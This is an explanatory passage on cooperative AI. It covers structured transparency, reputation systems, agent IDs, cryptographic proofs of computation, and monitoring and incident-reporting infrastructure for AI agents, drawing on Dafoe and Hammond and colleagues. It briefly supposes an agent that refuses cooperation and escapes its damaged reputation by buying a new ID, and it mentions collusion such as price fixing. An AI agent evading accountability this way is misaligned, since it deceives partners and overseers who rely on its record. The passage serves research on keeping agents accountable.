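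*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a partial solution called *structured transparency*, which lets someone use information for a narrow purpose while the rest stays private. For example, medical researchers might train a model on patients' records without seeing the records. Access to an agent's activity log could be limited in a similar way. A prospective partner might learn only whether the agent had kept its past agreements, while an investigator could open the full log after an accident. A single number summarising the agent's record would be enough for image scoring. Norms such as consistent standing depend on the context of each refusal to cooperate, so they would require a fuller record or a trusted judge.

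### Identity and activity records

Dafoe and colleagues treat reputation as collateral, which an agent loses if it breaks an agreement. They recommend research on better reputation systems and on verifying agents' identities, and they suggest using tamper-proof recordings from self-driving cars' sensors as evidence after a crash. They also warn that cooperation can hurt outsiders, as when criminals use reputation systems to trade or when firms fix prices.

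Five years later, Hammond and colleagues gave more attention to the agents' identities. They drew on proposals by Chan and others from 2024 and 2025 for unique agent IDs and for wider "agent infrastructure", including ways to undo an agent's actions. An ID would let others link an agent's behaviour from one encounter to the next, a link that anonymous agents can avoid.

How well this works depends on how easily an agent can get a new ID. In the earlier example of indirect reciprocity, an agent saved 1 by refusing to help and lost 1.5 on average through its damaged reputation. If it could avoid that loss by giving up 0.5 for a new ID, it would gain 0.5 by refusing. Operators can create and delete software agents almost at will, so an ID must be traceable to a person or company that cannot disappear as easily. The ID should also show when the underlying model has changed, because a good record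 earned by an old version is weak evidence about a new one.

IDs do not prove that an operator is running the agent it claims to run. Hammond and colleagues suggest using cryptographic proofs of which computation took place, which could let an outsider check the claim without seeing private data. They also discuss letting agents read one another's code or simulate one another before interacting, which in theory could allow cooperation between agents with no shared history.

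The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Reputation systems have long operated in online commerce, and Hammond and colleagues use online marketplaces to argue for agent IDs, but that evidence comes from people and firms, which mostly cannot copy themselves. Hammond and colleagues also say that nobody had yet found a practical application for agents that read one another's code, and that nobody had studied mutual simulation among strategic agents in the real world.

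They also recommend documents that record which products depend on which models, so that a regulator can see where one fault might spread. They worry that companies will build the infrastructure that makes agents more useful, such as communication protocols, but too little of what mainly benefits others, such as tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. This is the testing problem on a larger scale. Each company would gain from its rivals' incident reports but would rather not pay for its own, so Hammond and colleagues think some government support may be justified.
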